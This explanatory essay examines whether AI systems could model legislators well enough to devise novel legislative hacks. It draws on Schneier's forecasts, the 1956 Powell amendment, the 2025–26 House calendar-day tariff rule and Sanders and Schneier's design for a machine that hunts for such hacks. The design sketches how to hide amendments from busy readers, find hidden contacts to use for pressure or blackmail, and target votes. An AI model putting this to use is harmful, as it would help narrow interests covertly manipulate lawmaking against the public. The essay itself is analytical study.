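# Whether AI systems can model people and groups well enough to devise novel legislative hacks

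## What a legislative hack is, and why devising one may require predicting people

A legislative hack follows the rules of the lawmaking process but defeats their purpose. The idea comes from Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist who applies the concepts of computer security to tax codes, markets and parliaments. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he predicted that AI systems would learn to find exploitable flaws in all of these, but he expected this to take longer for legislatures than for most other systems. He wrote that it would be "a long time" before AIs could model how people behave, both alone and in groups, or invent "novel ways to hack legislative processes". As a test, he asked whether an AI could independently discover gerrymandering, the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party.

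His reason was ambiguity. He argued that before a program can hack a system, somebody has to put the rules into a form the computer can handle, set it a goal, and give it feedback on its performance. The board game Go offers all three. Financial regulation comes close, and Schneier guessed that novel machine-made hacks of finance were not very far off. He grouped legislatures with sports. To invent the curved hockey stick, a machine would need to know about the players' bodies and the flight of the puck as well as the rules. By the same reasoning, a machine would need to know about a parliament's members to hack it. He gave no date, but he tied such hacks to the arrival of a general AI with a broad understanding of the world. Elsewhere in the essay he put the practical uses of general AI "probably decades away", so the natural reading of "a long time" is decades.

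Schneier also hedged, writing that advances in AI are discontinuous and that his own teachers in the early 1980s had told him no computer would ever master Go. His book-length version of the argument, *A Hacker's Mind* (2023), ends with AI systems as hackers. In *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, an article from the same year, Schneier (2023) seemed to expect such hacking sooner than he had in the 2021 essay. He expected AI "someday soon" to optimise lobbying strategy and to write microlegislation, meaning tiny pieces of law that covertly serve one person or group. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports that he was reluctant to date the first fully autonomous AI hackers of any kind, but expected them sooner than anyone thinks. That expectation has held up for computer systems. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, wrote that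 AI agents were already hacking computers and improving faster than most people had expected.

Schneier's 2021 sentence makes two predictions, one about modelling people and one about inventing legislative hacks. He did not state whether the second depends on the first. The answer depends on what a legislative hack involves.

### How a bill passes, and where the openings are

Most legislatures follow a similar process, though the details differ between countries. A member or the government introduces a bill. A committee, a small group of members who specialise in the subject, studies and amends it, and can often let it die. Whoever controls the agenda (in the US House of Representatives, the leaders of the majority party) decides whether and when the full chamber will debate the bill, and which amendments members may offer. Then the chamber votes. If there are two chambers, both usually have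 to agree on the same text, and in many countries a president can sign or veto it. A presiding officer settles procedural disputes, though the members can often overrule the officer. Courts may later strike the law down.

Each of these steps has rules, and somebody exercises judgement at nearly every one. In *Machine Learning Featurizations for AI Hacking of Political Systems*, Sanders and Schneier (2021) sketched a design for a machine that would look for legislative hacks. They thought legislatures were a logical first test case for political hacking because much of the relevant communication is on the public record and the process ends in yes-or-no votes by a known list of members. They also added a second test question to Schneier's, which was whether an AI could discover the filibuster.

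In a filibuster, members of a minority talk, or threaten to talk, for as long as it takes to prevent a vote. Schneier, in *New Book*, the announcement of *A Hacker's Mind*, credits the invention to the Roman senator Cato the Younger in 60 BCE. Gerrymandering is easiest to see in numbers. Take fifty voters in five districts of ten, and a party with twenty supporters. If the mapmaker puts six of those supporters in each of three districts, the party wins three seats out of five with 40 per cent of the vote. (Strictly, this is a hack of the elections that fill the chamber, so it sits at the edge of the category.)

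A rider is a provision that its sponsors attach to a bill on another matter, preferably one that has to pass. Under the rules of the US Congress, the yearly bills that fund the government must not make policy, which belongs in separate legislation. Center for Effective Government's *Policy Riders* describes how members have put policy into the funding bills anyway for decades. They usually add a sentence that bars any of the bill's money from going to a named purpose. Although this is formally a limit on spending, it can stop an agency from enforcing a law, at least until the next year's bill.

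### Loopholes, bargains and crimes

A loophole is a gap between what an existing rule says and what it was meant to achieve, and anyone who finds one can use it without changing the law. Schneier uses the US Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 to contrast loopholes with provisions that lobbyists get written into law. The act capped the deduction for property taxes from 2018 onwards, so some taxpayers tried to exploit a loophole by paying their 2018 taxes in 2017. The act also contained a special break for oil and gas investment partnerships, which Schneier attributes to lobbyists. *Hacking the Tax Code* classes that kind of insertion as a hack of the process that makes tax law. In Berghel's *Bruce Schneier on AI Security (Interview)*, Schneier says that the truly wealthy can have a flaw added to the tax code, rather than relying on an accountant to find an existing one and sell it to them.

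The two jobs differ a good deal for a machine, because the accountant needs the text of the law and some idea of how the tax authority will read it, while the lobbyist needs legislators' votes.

Hacks are fairly easy to distinguish from law-breaking. The rules either permit a hack or are silent about it, as Schneier says in the Ash Center's *hacking can harm and heal democracy*, so bribing a committee chair is not a hack. Hacks are much harder to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. A senator who trades her vote on a farm bill for a bridge in her state is doing what legislatures exist to let people do. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* (2023) treats lobbying as a long-standing part of such give-and-take and says the danger of microlegislation is concealment, since nobody can easily tell whom it benefits. But concealment can't be the whole test, because a filibuster is a hack that happens in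 full view. On Schneier's definition, a hack differs from a bargain because it uses a rule in a way its designers neither wanted nor foresaw.

Intent is also the weakest part of the definition, and Schneier concedes that it is subjective. A legislature has no single designer. Many American senators would defend the filibuster as a protection that minorities in the chamber should have, and the people who gerrymander a map often have legal authority to draw it. Whether something counts as a hack can also change over time. According to *Hacking the Tax Code*, the authority in charge may block a hack or allow it, and if it does neither, the hack slowly becomes the normal way of doing things. A summary of *A Hacker's Mind* gives the US Senate filibuster as an example. Most of the standard examples are therefore former hacks, and a machine that proposed one of them today would not have devised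 anything new.

### What would count as novel

In the demanding sense, a hack is novel if no source describes it, so no system could have retrieved it from its training texts. Schneier's example of machine originality is novel in this sense. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a 37th move that, by Schneier's account, no human would have chosen.

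A move can also be new to one place after long use in another. Members of a chamber that has never seen a delaying tactic familiar in Rome may be as unprepared for it as if it had just been invented. A move can also combine familiar parts in a new way. The corporate tax scheme known as the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich" used ordinary subsidiary companies under the laws of several countries, and its advantage came from how those laws interacted.

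These differences matter a lot for testing Schneier's claim, though they hardly matter to the people a hack affects. A system with a good memory for parliamentary history could reuse old moves in new settings, which would be useful to a lobbyist but would be little evidence of whether the system can invent new ones. Novelty in the demanding sense is also hard to prove, because lobbyists do not publish their best tricks.

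### Five things the machine would have to do

Suppose a company wants an agency to stop enforcing a regulation, but no majority would vote for a bill that openly required this. An AI system trying to do it through a rider would need five abilities.

1. It has to read the rules. Here that means working out that funding bills may not make policy, and that a ban on spending can do much the same work.
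2. It has to generate candidate moves: which bill, at which stage, in whose name, in what words. There will be thousands, nearly all of them worthless.
3. It has to predict individuals. Will the committee chair accept the sentence? Which members dislike it more than they fear a government shutdown? In a closely divided chamber everything may turn on the pivotal legislator, the member whose vote decides whether the proposal passes.
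4. It has to predict the group, which is more than the sum of its members because they watch each other. Leaders make trades. A party that was indifferent on Monday may close ranks on Tuesday, after a newspaper names the company that benefits. Opponents may copy the trick next year. A forecast that stops at the moment before anybody notices is only half a forecast.
5. It has to predict the referees. An opponent can raise a point of order, a formal objection that the provision breaks the chamber's rules, and the presiding officer must then decide. Courts may get their turn later.

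The first of these abilities is of little use without the last. Nick Levinson, a reader who commented under Schneier's book announcement, described checking a statute on school districts against the official map and finding a boundary that stopped about a block short. The defect was real, but nobody could exploit it because the board of elections supplied the missing stretch, as American law allows agencies to do. He expected AI systems to produce so many false positives like this that people would stop using them to find hacks until a much more advanced generation arrived. That forecast is one commenter's opinion, but agencies can block hacks in this way. The US tax authority did so with the property-tax manoeuvre of 2017, ruling within days of the year's end that most of the prepayments did not qualify.

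A machine may need to predict how legislators will behave because it can't easily learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo did by playing against itself. A legislature passes its main funding bills only once a year, the outcome of any one attempt depends on many other things, and everyone who sees a trick fail will be on guard against it. Of Schneier's three conditions for a machine hacker, feedback is the one that legislatures meet least well. A good simulation of the members would provide that feedback, which is the best reason to think that his two predictions belong together.

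Some hacks, however, may require little or no prediction of people. A single member can use some procedural rights without anyone else's vote. Other hacks rely on busy legislators not reading long bills, which is easy to predict. Schneier notes that parts of the 2017 tax act were handwritten, and he finds it "pretty much inconceivable" that anyone who voted on it knew precisely what was in it. Hiding a provision in such a bill requires predicting little more than inattention, at least until somebody finds it. A human lobbyist working with the AI system could also supply the judgement about people.

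### Language models, simulated agents and how to score them

Most recent attempts at the predictive part use language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce more of it. In 2021, when the leading example was GPT-3, Schneier described such models as a sophisticated kind of statistical parroting. In 2024 he told Berghel that chatbots are basically prediction engines that estimate the likely next word. Language models can process statutes, rulebooks and debates in ordinary prose. This greatly weakens his condition that somebody must first formalise the rules, though the need for feedback remains.

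A simulated agent is a language model that its makers have instructed or trained to answer and act as a particular person or type of person. Schneier, in *How AI Will Change Democracy*, mentions work in which models adopt personas and answer poll questions from their points of view, and he thinks this could supplement polls without replacing them. *Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) applied the idea to lawmakers, using agents to stand in for individual senators on the Intelligence Committee in simulated discussions. It reported realistic debate and, under certain conditions, bipartisan solutions. Realistic debate is a weaker achievement than a correct forecast, because an agent can sound like a senator without predicting how she will vote.

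Forecasts should be compared with a baseline, the score that a simple rule would get. Suppose the majority party in a chamber of 100 has 52 members and supports a bill, while the other 48 members oppose it. Three members of the majority defect, and the bill fails 49 to 51. The rule "everyone votes with their party" predicts 97 of the 100 votes correctly but gets the result wrong. A model that made the same predictions would be 97 per cent accurate, but it would have shown no skill and would have missed the three defectors, the members a legislative hacker needs to predict. The same problem arises in predicting which bills will become law. Only a few in every hundred bills introduced in the US Congress do, so anyone who predicts that every bill will fail is right more than nine times in ten.

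Some patterns go beyond party. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* describes research by the political scientist Amy McKay, who found that when interest groups contributed to specific senators on a committee, the amendments those groups wanted were more likely to succeed. The article concludes that computer models can predict the likely fate of an amendment, and calls this a critical piece of an AI lobbyist. That seems fair for familiar kinds of amendment, but past amendments are weaker evidence about a novel hack, which by definition no committee has seen before.

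The other hazard is leakage. If a model's training data include news reports of a vote, the model can "predict" that vote by remembering it, and its score then doesn't measure how well it would predict future votes. Researchers can guard against this by testing on votes held after the training data end, or on votes in an invented chamber. Leakage also spoils Schneier's test question in its original form. Any language model trained on a broad range of internet text has read about gerrymandering, so it wouldn't be discovering the practice independently if it proposed it. A fair version would need a model whose training text predates gerrymandering, or an invented political system with an equally good trick that nobody has written down.

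## Two hacks made by legislators: the Powell amendment and the House calendar rule

Human legislators find hacks without simulating their colleagues, and two cases from the US House of Representatives show what they need to know instead. In 1956 the House voted to add a ban on racial segregation to a bill that would pay for new schools, then voted the bill down. In 2025 House leaders blocked votes on President Trump's tariffs by having the House declare that days would not count as calendar days.

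### The Powell amendment

American schools were overcrowded in the 1950s, and the 1956 bill offered federal money to build more. Two years earlier the Supreme Court had ruled segregation in public schools unconstitutional, and many southern districts were refusing to comply. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black Democrat from New York, proposed to withhold the money from any district that disobeyed the ruling. *The Powell Amendment*, a March 1956 article in Harvard's student newspaper, the Crimson, reports his argument that federal money for segregated buildings would encourage southern districts to get round the law. The House adopted his amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194.

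The political scientist William Riker made these two votes famous. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) and *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986), he attributed them to a killer amendment, one that some members support because they expect it to sink the bill. In his account, the manipulators were Republicans who opposed federal aid to schools, not Powell.

The House could choose the amended bill, the bare bill (without Powell's amendment) or no bill. In a simplified version of Riker's account, the members formed three blocs, none of them a majority.

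| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Bare bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Bare bill | No bill | Amended bill |
| Republicans against federal aid | No bill | Amended bill | Bare bill |

Northern Democrats wanted both federal spending on schools and desegregation. Southern Democrats wanted the spending, but would rather go without it than desegregate. Republicans wanted no such spending, but if there had to be some, they preferred that it not go to segregated schools.

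Now compare the outcomes in pairs.

- Amended bill against bare bill: the northern Democrats and the Republicans prefer the amended bill, so it wins.
- Bare bill against no bill: the northern and southern Democrats prefer the bare bill, so it wins.
- No bill against amended bill: the southern Democrats and the Republicans prefer no bill, so it wins.

This is a voting cycle. Each bloc ranks the outcomes consistently, but whichever outcome the House picks, some majority would prefer another. The result therefore depends on the order of the votes. The House votes on amendments first and on the whole bill last, and with these preferences that order leads to no bill passing.

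A member who looked ahead could see that the bill would pass without the amendment and fail with it, so the vote on the amendment would decide whether there was any school money at all. Northern Democrats could have saved the bill by voting against an amendment they agreed with, which political scientists call strategic or sophisticated voting. Most of them didn't. Riker's explanation was that they had voters who cared about civil rights, and a public vote against desegregation would have been very hard to explain to them. Republicans didn't have this problem, and by Riker's count, just under a hundred members, nearly all of them Republicans, voted for the amendment and then against the bill.

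The manoeuvre was no secret. In March, The Harvard Crimson had warned that Powell would "probably kill all chance of federal aid to school construction" unless he withdrew the amendment. It expected the amended bill to pass the House on northern votes and die in the Senate, but the bill died in the House. By 1963, the newspaper's *Powell's Amendments* described the "game" as familiar and its rules as simple. Exposure did the manoeuvre little harm because it worked by forcing members to take a position in public.

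### Whether the cycle existed

The House never held a vote between the bare bill and no bill. Riker inferred that the bare bill had a majority, and his whole account depends on that inference. If he was wrong, there was no cycle, and the bill would have failed even without the amendment. The final vote was 194 to 224, so even if every supporter had also voted for the bare bill, at least 16 opponents would have had to switch for it to pass. Those votes may have been hard to find even among the roughly one hundred southern Democrats in the House, because many southerners distrusted federal involvement in their schools with or without Powell's amendment.

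In *Sophisticated Voting in Congress* (1990), Keith Krehbiel and Douglas Rivers argued that the recorded votes gave little reason to believe that the bill would have passed without the amendment, or that many members had voted strategically. John Gilmour went further in *The Powell Amendment Voting Cycle: An Obituary* (2001) and concluded that the cycle never existed.

The Republicans' motives are also unclear. If they preferred the amended bill to the bare one, as in the table, there was a cycle, but their votes for the amendment were sincere and nobody was playing a trick. If they instead disliked the amended bill most of all and voted for the amendment only to sink the bill, they were playing a trick, but there was no cycle, because the bare bill would have beaten both alternatives in honest votes. Both explanations produce the same voting record, so anyone trying to learn legislators'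 motives from roll-call votes alone, whether a political scientist or a machine, would have trouble telling them apart.

Despite these rebuttals, Riker's account still explains well how a killer amendment can work, but it is poor evidence that the Powell amendment changed the result. Political scientists have identified only a handful of successful killer amendments in the history of Congress, perhaps because a bill's supporters can usually anticipate them and vote them down. An AI system trying to learn the technique would therefore have very few past examples.

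### Heresthetic and McKelvey's theorem

Riker coined the word heresthetic, from a Greek root for choosing, for the art of winning by restructuring the choice people face. He contrasted it with rhetoric, the art of winning by persuasion. The Powell amendment added a second issue, race, to a bill about money, and so divided Democrats who agreed about the money. Nobody had to be persuaded, because southerners already opposed desegregation and Republicans already opposed spending.

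Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem suggests how much room there is for such hacks. It treats policies as points in a space with at least two dimensions, such as the amount of school aid and the speed of desegregation. Each member has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. The chamber votes on two proposals at a time by majority rule, and each member votes honestly for the closer one. Unless the ideal points form a rare symmetrical pattern, no policy beats all the others.

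McKelvey showed that in this situation the majority's preferences cycle through the entire space. For any two policies x and y, a finite chain of proposals leads from x to y, and each proposal beats the one before it. Someone who controlled the agenda and knew every member's ideal point could therefore lead the chamber to any policy, even one that every member likes less than the policy they started with.

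An example about dividing money shows how such a chain works, although it involves shares rather than distances. Members A, B and C divide 100 dollars by majority vote, and A decides what they vote on.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 33 | 33 | 34 | |
| First | 50 | 50 | 0 | A and B |
| Second | 60 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
| Third | 99 | 1 | 0 | A and B |

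After three honest majority votes, A has nearly everything. B helped bring this about, and would have voted against the first proposal if he had foreseen the result.

The theorem shows that such manoeuvres are possible in principle, but it is little help in predicting them. It assumes an agenda setter who knows everybody's preferences and can make any proposal, as many times as she likes, to members who never look ahead. In real chambers the rules limit amendments and some members do look ahead, and later theorists found that both considerably narrow the range of reachable results. A forecaster who knew all the members' preferences would still need to know who controls the agenda, what that person will propose and how far ahead the others can see. Each proposal in a sequence also needs its own majority, so an error about one or two members can make the sequence fail.

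### Days that did not count

The hack of 2025 was simpler, because the people behind it already controlled the agenda and needed only to hold their own party together.

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a president who declares an emergency gains extra powers, and section 202 lets Congress end the emergency. Roll Call's *House majority rules when a calendar day isn't what it seems* (2025) explains that once a member introduces a resolution to terminate an emergency, the committee has 15 calendar days to send it back to the chamber, which must vote three days later. According to the newsletter Wake Up To Politics, the law's framers foresaw that a Congress controlled by the president's party might not want to hold such a vote, so they guaranteed one regardless of who introduced the resolution.

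Trump declared an emergency on 1 February 2025 and used it as the basis for tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On 6 March Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, introduced two resolutions that would have removed that basis for the tariffs on Canada and Mexico. The House therefore faced votes on the resolutions by 24 March.

On 11 March the Republican majority brought a "rule" to the House floor. A rule is a resolution that sets the terms for debating particular bills, and members of the majority normally vote for it. This one covered three measures, including the bill that would prevent a government shutdown that week. Its last section, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 211* (2025), declared that "Each day for the remainder of the first session" of that Congress "shall not constitute a calendar day" for the purposes of section 202, with respect to resolutions ending the February emergency.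 This meant that the fifteen calendar days could not run out during that session. The House agreed to the rule by 216 to 214, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex.

The House could do this because the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, and section 202 preserves the right of either chamber to change the procedure. The clause therefore followed the rules while defeating the purpose of the deadline. In December 2018 House leaders had used the rule for a farm bill to switch off a similar guarantee of a vote on the war in Yemen, so the clause was not novel in the demanding sense.

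It did not depend on concealment either. Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that writes these rules, told the House before the vote that Republicans had slipped the clause in "hoping nobody would notice", but the House still adopted it (Congressional Record, *Providing for Consideration of H.J. Res. 25*, 2025). On 8 April, 28 days after the clause was adopted, he tested it by moving to take one of the resolutions away from its committee. The presiding officer ruled him out of order because "the requisite 15 calendar days have not elapsed" (Congressional Record, 2025).

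On 9 April the House used the same device for a second emergency, the one behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs, with the block to last until 30 September. In September House leaders tried to extend both blocks to 31 March 2026 and to cover a third emergency. For the third, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 707* (2025) provided that section 202 "shall not apply", instead of declaring that days did not count as calendar days.

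This time the rule lacked the votes to pass at first because six Republicans voted no. Deseret News (2025) reported that leaders held a five-minute vote open while they bargained on the floor for 46 minutes. Three of the six switched, and the rule passed by 213 to 211. One of the three, Tom McClintock of California, wrote in *Vote Note* (2025) that he voted yes only after the Speaker, Mike Johnson, agreed to move the end date up to 31 January and to convene a Republican working group on tariffs. The new date appeared the next day in the rule for another funding bill, reproduced in the Congressional Record (2025) for 17 September.

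The block expired on 31 January 2026. On 10 February the leaders tried to restore it until 31 July, again at the end of a rule for unrelated bills. They postponed the vote by seven hours and kept it open for almost 90 minutes, according to Axios' *GOP revolt opens up lane for votes on challenging Trump tariffs* (2026), but lost 214 to 217. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency behind the Canadian tariffs. Reason's *The U.S. House Just Voted To Stop Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs on Imports* (2026) pointed out that this was far short of the majority needed to override a veto, so the victory might be purely symbolic.

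### What changed in the coalition

The device was essentially the same each time. Three Republicans voted against the rule in September and three in February, so a larger Republican rebellion does not explain its defeat.

The Washington Times (2025) named the three Republicans who voted no in September as Kevin Kiley, Thomas Massie and Victoria Spartz. In February they were Kiley, Massie and Don Bacon. The number of Republicans voting yes rose from 213 to 214, but the larger change was among Democrats. If three of the 211 votes against the rule in September were Republican, then 208 were Democratic. In February, 214 Democrats voted no, according to the party totals in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, February 10th, 2026* (2026). With September's Democratic numbers, the February rule would have passed by 214 to 211. It failed largely because six more Democrats voted no, through a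 mixture of attendance and newly filled seats.

The Republican holdouts still mattered, because the leaders needed to win over a different number of them each time. In September they persuaded exactly as many as they needed, since one more defection would have tied the vote, and a tied vote fails. In February they needed two of the final three to switch, and none did. Johnson told reporters afterwards, "I need unanimity every day, and we didn't get it tonight" (Stracqualursi and Main, 2026, *Three House Republicans cross party lines to block effort to shield Trump*).

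The members' reasons varied. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Kiley said that he always voted for rules unless somebody was abusing the form to make policy, and that he had understood that the "accounting trick" would end, as agreed, at the end of January. Bacon had switched to yes in September, when the leaders shortened the block, but that concession had expired by February. He was also retiring, which may have left the leaders with less to offer or threaten him with. But Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) reported that the leaders won over Dan Newhouse, who was also retiring, late in the vote.

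Spartz switched in the opposite direction to Bacon. She announced on the day that she would vote no and then voted yes, a switch she had also made on several other key votes, according to Roll Call. McClintock, a self-described tariff sceptic, supported the rule because the Supreme Court was due to decide by summer whether the tariffs were lawful. Another Republican, unnamed in Semafor's *House clears way for tariff votes* (2026), was also "no fan of tariffs" but voted for the rule, citing the veto Trump would use against any resolution ending them.

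Two simple methods of prediction would each have been partly right. Assuming that every September rebel would vote the same way again would have given the right number of defectors, because the errors about Spartz and Bacon cancel out. That forecast would still have missed the result unless it also included the extra Democrats. Someone who relied on public statements would have expected four defectors, and would have been right about the result but wrong about Spartz.

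### What each hack required

Both hacks involved all five abilities that the rider example required, from reading the rules to predicting the referees, but in very different proportions.

| Ability | Powell amendment | Calendar-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rules | The House votes on amendments first and on the whole bill last | The deadline runs in calendar days, and a House majority can change how the House counts them |
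| Generating the move | Find a second issue that divides the bill's supporters | Redefine one term, inside a resolution that the majority's members rarely oppose |
| Predicting individuals | Northern Democrats will not vote against desegregation in public | A few doubtful Republicans will accept a shorter block, or will give way under pressure |
| Predicting the group | Northerners will not coordinate to save the bare bill, and southerners will desert the amended one | The majority will stay together at every renewal, against however many Democrats turn up |
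| Predicting the referees | Hardly any: the fight was over votes | The presiding officer will apply the clause literally |

Nearly all the difficulty of the Powell amendment lay in predicting how types of members, rather than particular members, would behave. A student newspaper could make most of these predictions from outside Congress. It was wrong about the chamber because it misjudged how the blocs' votes would add up in the House, and scholars debating Riker's cycle still disagreed about that count decades later.

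The calendar-day rule required a careful reading of one statute and a sentence of drafting, with a precedent to copy. In March 2025, predicting the vote took little more than assuming that everyone would vote with their party, and the threat of a shutdown made that more likely. By February 2026, passing the same sentence depended on three or four particular people, two of whom had changed sides since the last vote. Modeling individuals had become more important because each renewal gave members another chance to object, and the leaders had already used up the concessions they could offer. Johnson's team had eleven months' experience with the clause and could question every Republican in person, but they still put it into the rule on a Monday and were unable to find the votes for it after trying all Tuesday.

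## Sanders and Schneier's design for a machine that hacks legislatures

Mike Johnson's team could ask each House Republican how he or she meant to vote, but a machine would have to infer this from data. In their 2021 paper, revised in 2023, Sanders and Schneier described what data it would need and how to arrange it. They started from Schneier's forecast that such machines were a long time away, and asked what would have to happen first. They didn't build any of it, and they thought a working machine would be "fundamentally negative for civilization". They justified publishing the design by analogy with computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw reports it to whoever controls the system. They argued that in a democracy the public controls the system.

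Most of the paper is about featurization, which means turning some part of the world into numbers that a learning program can process. A photograph, for example, becomes a grid of pixel values. There is no standard way to represent a parliament as numbers, so Sanders and Schneier proposed two.

### Legislators as a graph

A graph here is a network of points (nodes) joined by lines (edges). Most nodes in the design are people or organisations, such as senators, lobbyists and constituents, but a bill or a budget line can also be a node. An edge is a relationship, such as regular meetings or membership of the same committee. The graph as a whole has a label, the outcome to predict, such as whether a bill passed.

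In symbols, a graph is G = (V, E), where V is the set of nodes and E the set of edges. For a graph with n nodes, the program receives three tables of numbers:

- X has one row per node and describes it: party, seniority, budget and so on.
- A has an entry for every pair of nodes and describes the relationship between them.
- Y has one row per graph and records the outcomes.

Suppose three senators, Adams, Brown and Clark, sit on a committee, and a lobbyist called Dale wants them to pass a bill. If A records only the number of meetings last month, it might look like this:

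| | Adams | Brown | Clark | Dale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Brown | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Clark | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dale | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A program trained on many such graphs could estimate the chance that this committee passes the bill. Dale could then change the zero between himself and Clark to a three and run the program again to see whether Clark is worth his time. The program could also estimate Clark's unstated position from Brown's, since Brown is the only person in the table whom Clark meets. It could look for missing edges too. If Brown keeps offering amendments that suit Dale, but the table shows no meetings between them, they may be in touch privately. Sanders and Schneier noted that a hacker could use such a hidden link to pressure a target through a third person, or for blackmail.

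Sanders and Schneier also suggested searching a trained model for patterns associated with certain outcomes, and they thought this task was the most relevant to whether an AI could discover gerrymandering. In their terms, a gerrymander is a recurring pattern in how a map assigns voters to districts. But the pattern can recur in the data only after somebody has invented it, so a program that found it this way would be recognising gerrymandering, not inventing it. Dale's method of changing the inputs and keeping whatever improves the predicted outcome is a better route to invention. A program that redrew district lines at random and kept the maps that won one party more seats would arrive at gerrymandering without having seen an example.

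It would reach that result only because somebody had specified that district lines can move. A search through this graph could recommend whom to lobby, but it could not have come up with the calendar-day rule, because House leaders changed the meaning of "calendar day" and nothing in X or A represents that meaning.

### Lawmaking as a sequence

The second format is a list of events in order. At each time t, x_t describes an event and y_t the outcome that goes with it. The model is a function f that turns a series of events into a series of predictions:

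ŷ_0, …, ŷ_T = f(x_0, …, x_T)

The hat on ŷ marks it as a prediction. In forecasting, f may use only events up to time t to compute ŷ_t, since later events haven't happened when the prediction is made.

In the paper's illustration, x_t is a row of ones and zeros showing who took part in a conversation. Here is an invented bill, with the program's estimate after each week:

| Week | Committee chair | Sponsor | Lobbyist | Estimated chance of passing |
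|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 35% |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 4 (predicted) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 45% |

The program generates the fourth week from the first three. A lobbyist could swap the first and third rows to test whether approaching the chair before the sponsor would have worked better. Sanders and Schneier's own example is estimating the chance that a sponsor withdraws a bill if a particular lobbyist contacts her before the first hearing. A hacker could generate many possible continuations to prepare for opponents' responses. He could also spread attempts over many legislatures, so that he needs only a few to succeed.

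This format suits the tariff votes better than a graph of a single moment. Don Bacon's switch from yes to no makes sense only when the events are in order, because the concession he had accepted expired between the two votes. A row of ones and zeros would show that Bacon and the leaders had talked, but not what they had agreed. The format allows richer descriptions of each event, but somebody would have to know what was in the agreement to enter it.

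### The shortage of examples

Both formats depend mainly on supervised learning, in which a program learns from past cases with known outcomes. Sanders and Schneier estimated that a graph model typically needs hundreds of nodes to predict node properties, thousands of edges to predict missing edges, and thousands of whole graphs to predict outcomes. They knew of no political dataset curated for these tasks.

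Congress can easily meet the first two requirements. It has 535 voting members, and the Senate alone has 4,950 pairs of senators. Whole graphs are harder to supply. One graph per Congress gives far too few, since the Congress that sits until January 2027 is only the 119th. One graph per bill gives thousands, but the same people appear in nearly all of them, so a thousand bills in one chamber contain much less information than a thousand separate chambers would.

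Sanders and Schneier expected the data to improve. Written records of debates and votes go back centuries, and a builder could start with rough links between members, such as shared committee seats. Private communication is harder to get, but they thought digital messages, disclosure laws and leaks would make some of it available. Much of what matters, however, is never written down. In September 2025, Republican leaders bargained on the House floor for 46 minutes, and the vote record shows only how each member ended up voting.

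A program that lacks data on one setting might apply what it has learned from others. The paper's examples are a state that has just adopted pollution rules already in force in dozens of other states, and a Congress with a long record on gun control but a short one on cybersecurity. *Which bills are lobbied?* (2020) similarly proposed training a model of lobbying on American bills and then applying it, with a small local sample, in English-speaking countries that publish less. Transfer works best when the new case resembles the old ones, so it ought to help more with reusing a known trick in a new chamber than with finding an entirely new trick.

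Sanders and Schneier also described a way to learn without past cases. Somebody could build a simulation of the political system and train a program in it by reinforcement learning, which means letting it try moves and rewarding those that work. They compared this to training military strategists in war games. It would supply the feedback that real legislatures give so rarely, and of everything in the design it seems the likeliest source of a truly new move. (Researchers have since used the method to find loopholes in simulated rule systems.)

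The program learns only to beat the simulation. If the simulated senators never read past page 900, it will learn to hide provisions on page 901, whether or not real senators' staff would find them there. The simulation would first need an accurate model of the members, which Schneier had said was a long time away.

Sanders and Schneier did not think such a machine was close. They considered humans using AI for parts of the job a more viable threat in the near term. They also listed the difficulty of politics as a possible safeguard, since generations of clever people have failed to get reliable results from it.

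### The AI microlegislator

In 2023 Sanders and Schneier described a more practical machine. *How AI Could Write Our Laws* opens with a 2013 Massachusetts bill that would have restricted the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. The bill appealed to privacy campaigners, but a legislator had introduced it at the request of Microsoft's lobbyists, who wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms. The machine would have three components and would find the smallest change to a bill or law that does the most for a narrow interest.

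The first part proposes amendments, using a language model that would learn to draft them from past amendments and the bills they belonged to. The model's summaries could also help to predict whether a human reader would notice a change, which requires very little modelling of people. Language models summarise long documents in much the way people expect, so if a summary leaves the amendment out, a busy senator may well miss it too.

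The second component estimates what each amendment would be worth to particular companies. Economists already model how a tax or regulation affects a firm's returns. Such a model could score the draft amendments, and the scores could be used to train the drafting system. Sanders and Schneier thought the hard part would be turning legal prose into figures an economic model can use.

The third component would work out how to pass the few most profitable amendments, which the second would pick from the millions produced by the first. It uses the graph design, with political actors as nodes, and might calculate how likely a contribution of a given size is to change a senator's vote. Human lobbyists would still have to supply the access and the money.

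Only the third component needs a detailed model of legislators. Sanders and Schneier's evidence for it was Amy McKay's research on the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare).

### What McKay measured

In *Stealth Lobbying*, McKay (2022) combined legislators' schedules, fundraising events, campaign contributions and the text of amendments. She compared the written preferences of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in the Finance Committee. She used plagiarism-detection software to find requests that had become legislative text, reasoning that an amendment in a lobbyist's words probably came from the lobbyist.

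The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians* gives the main results. The chairman's mark is the draft the committee works from.

| Outcome for a group | No contribution to committee members | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its preferences met in the chairman's mark | 22% | 41% |
| Share of its requests met in the committee's report | 26% | 43% |
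| Predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted | 7% | 26% |

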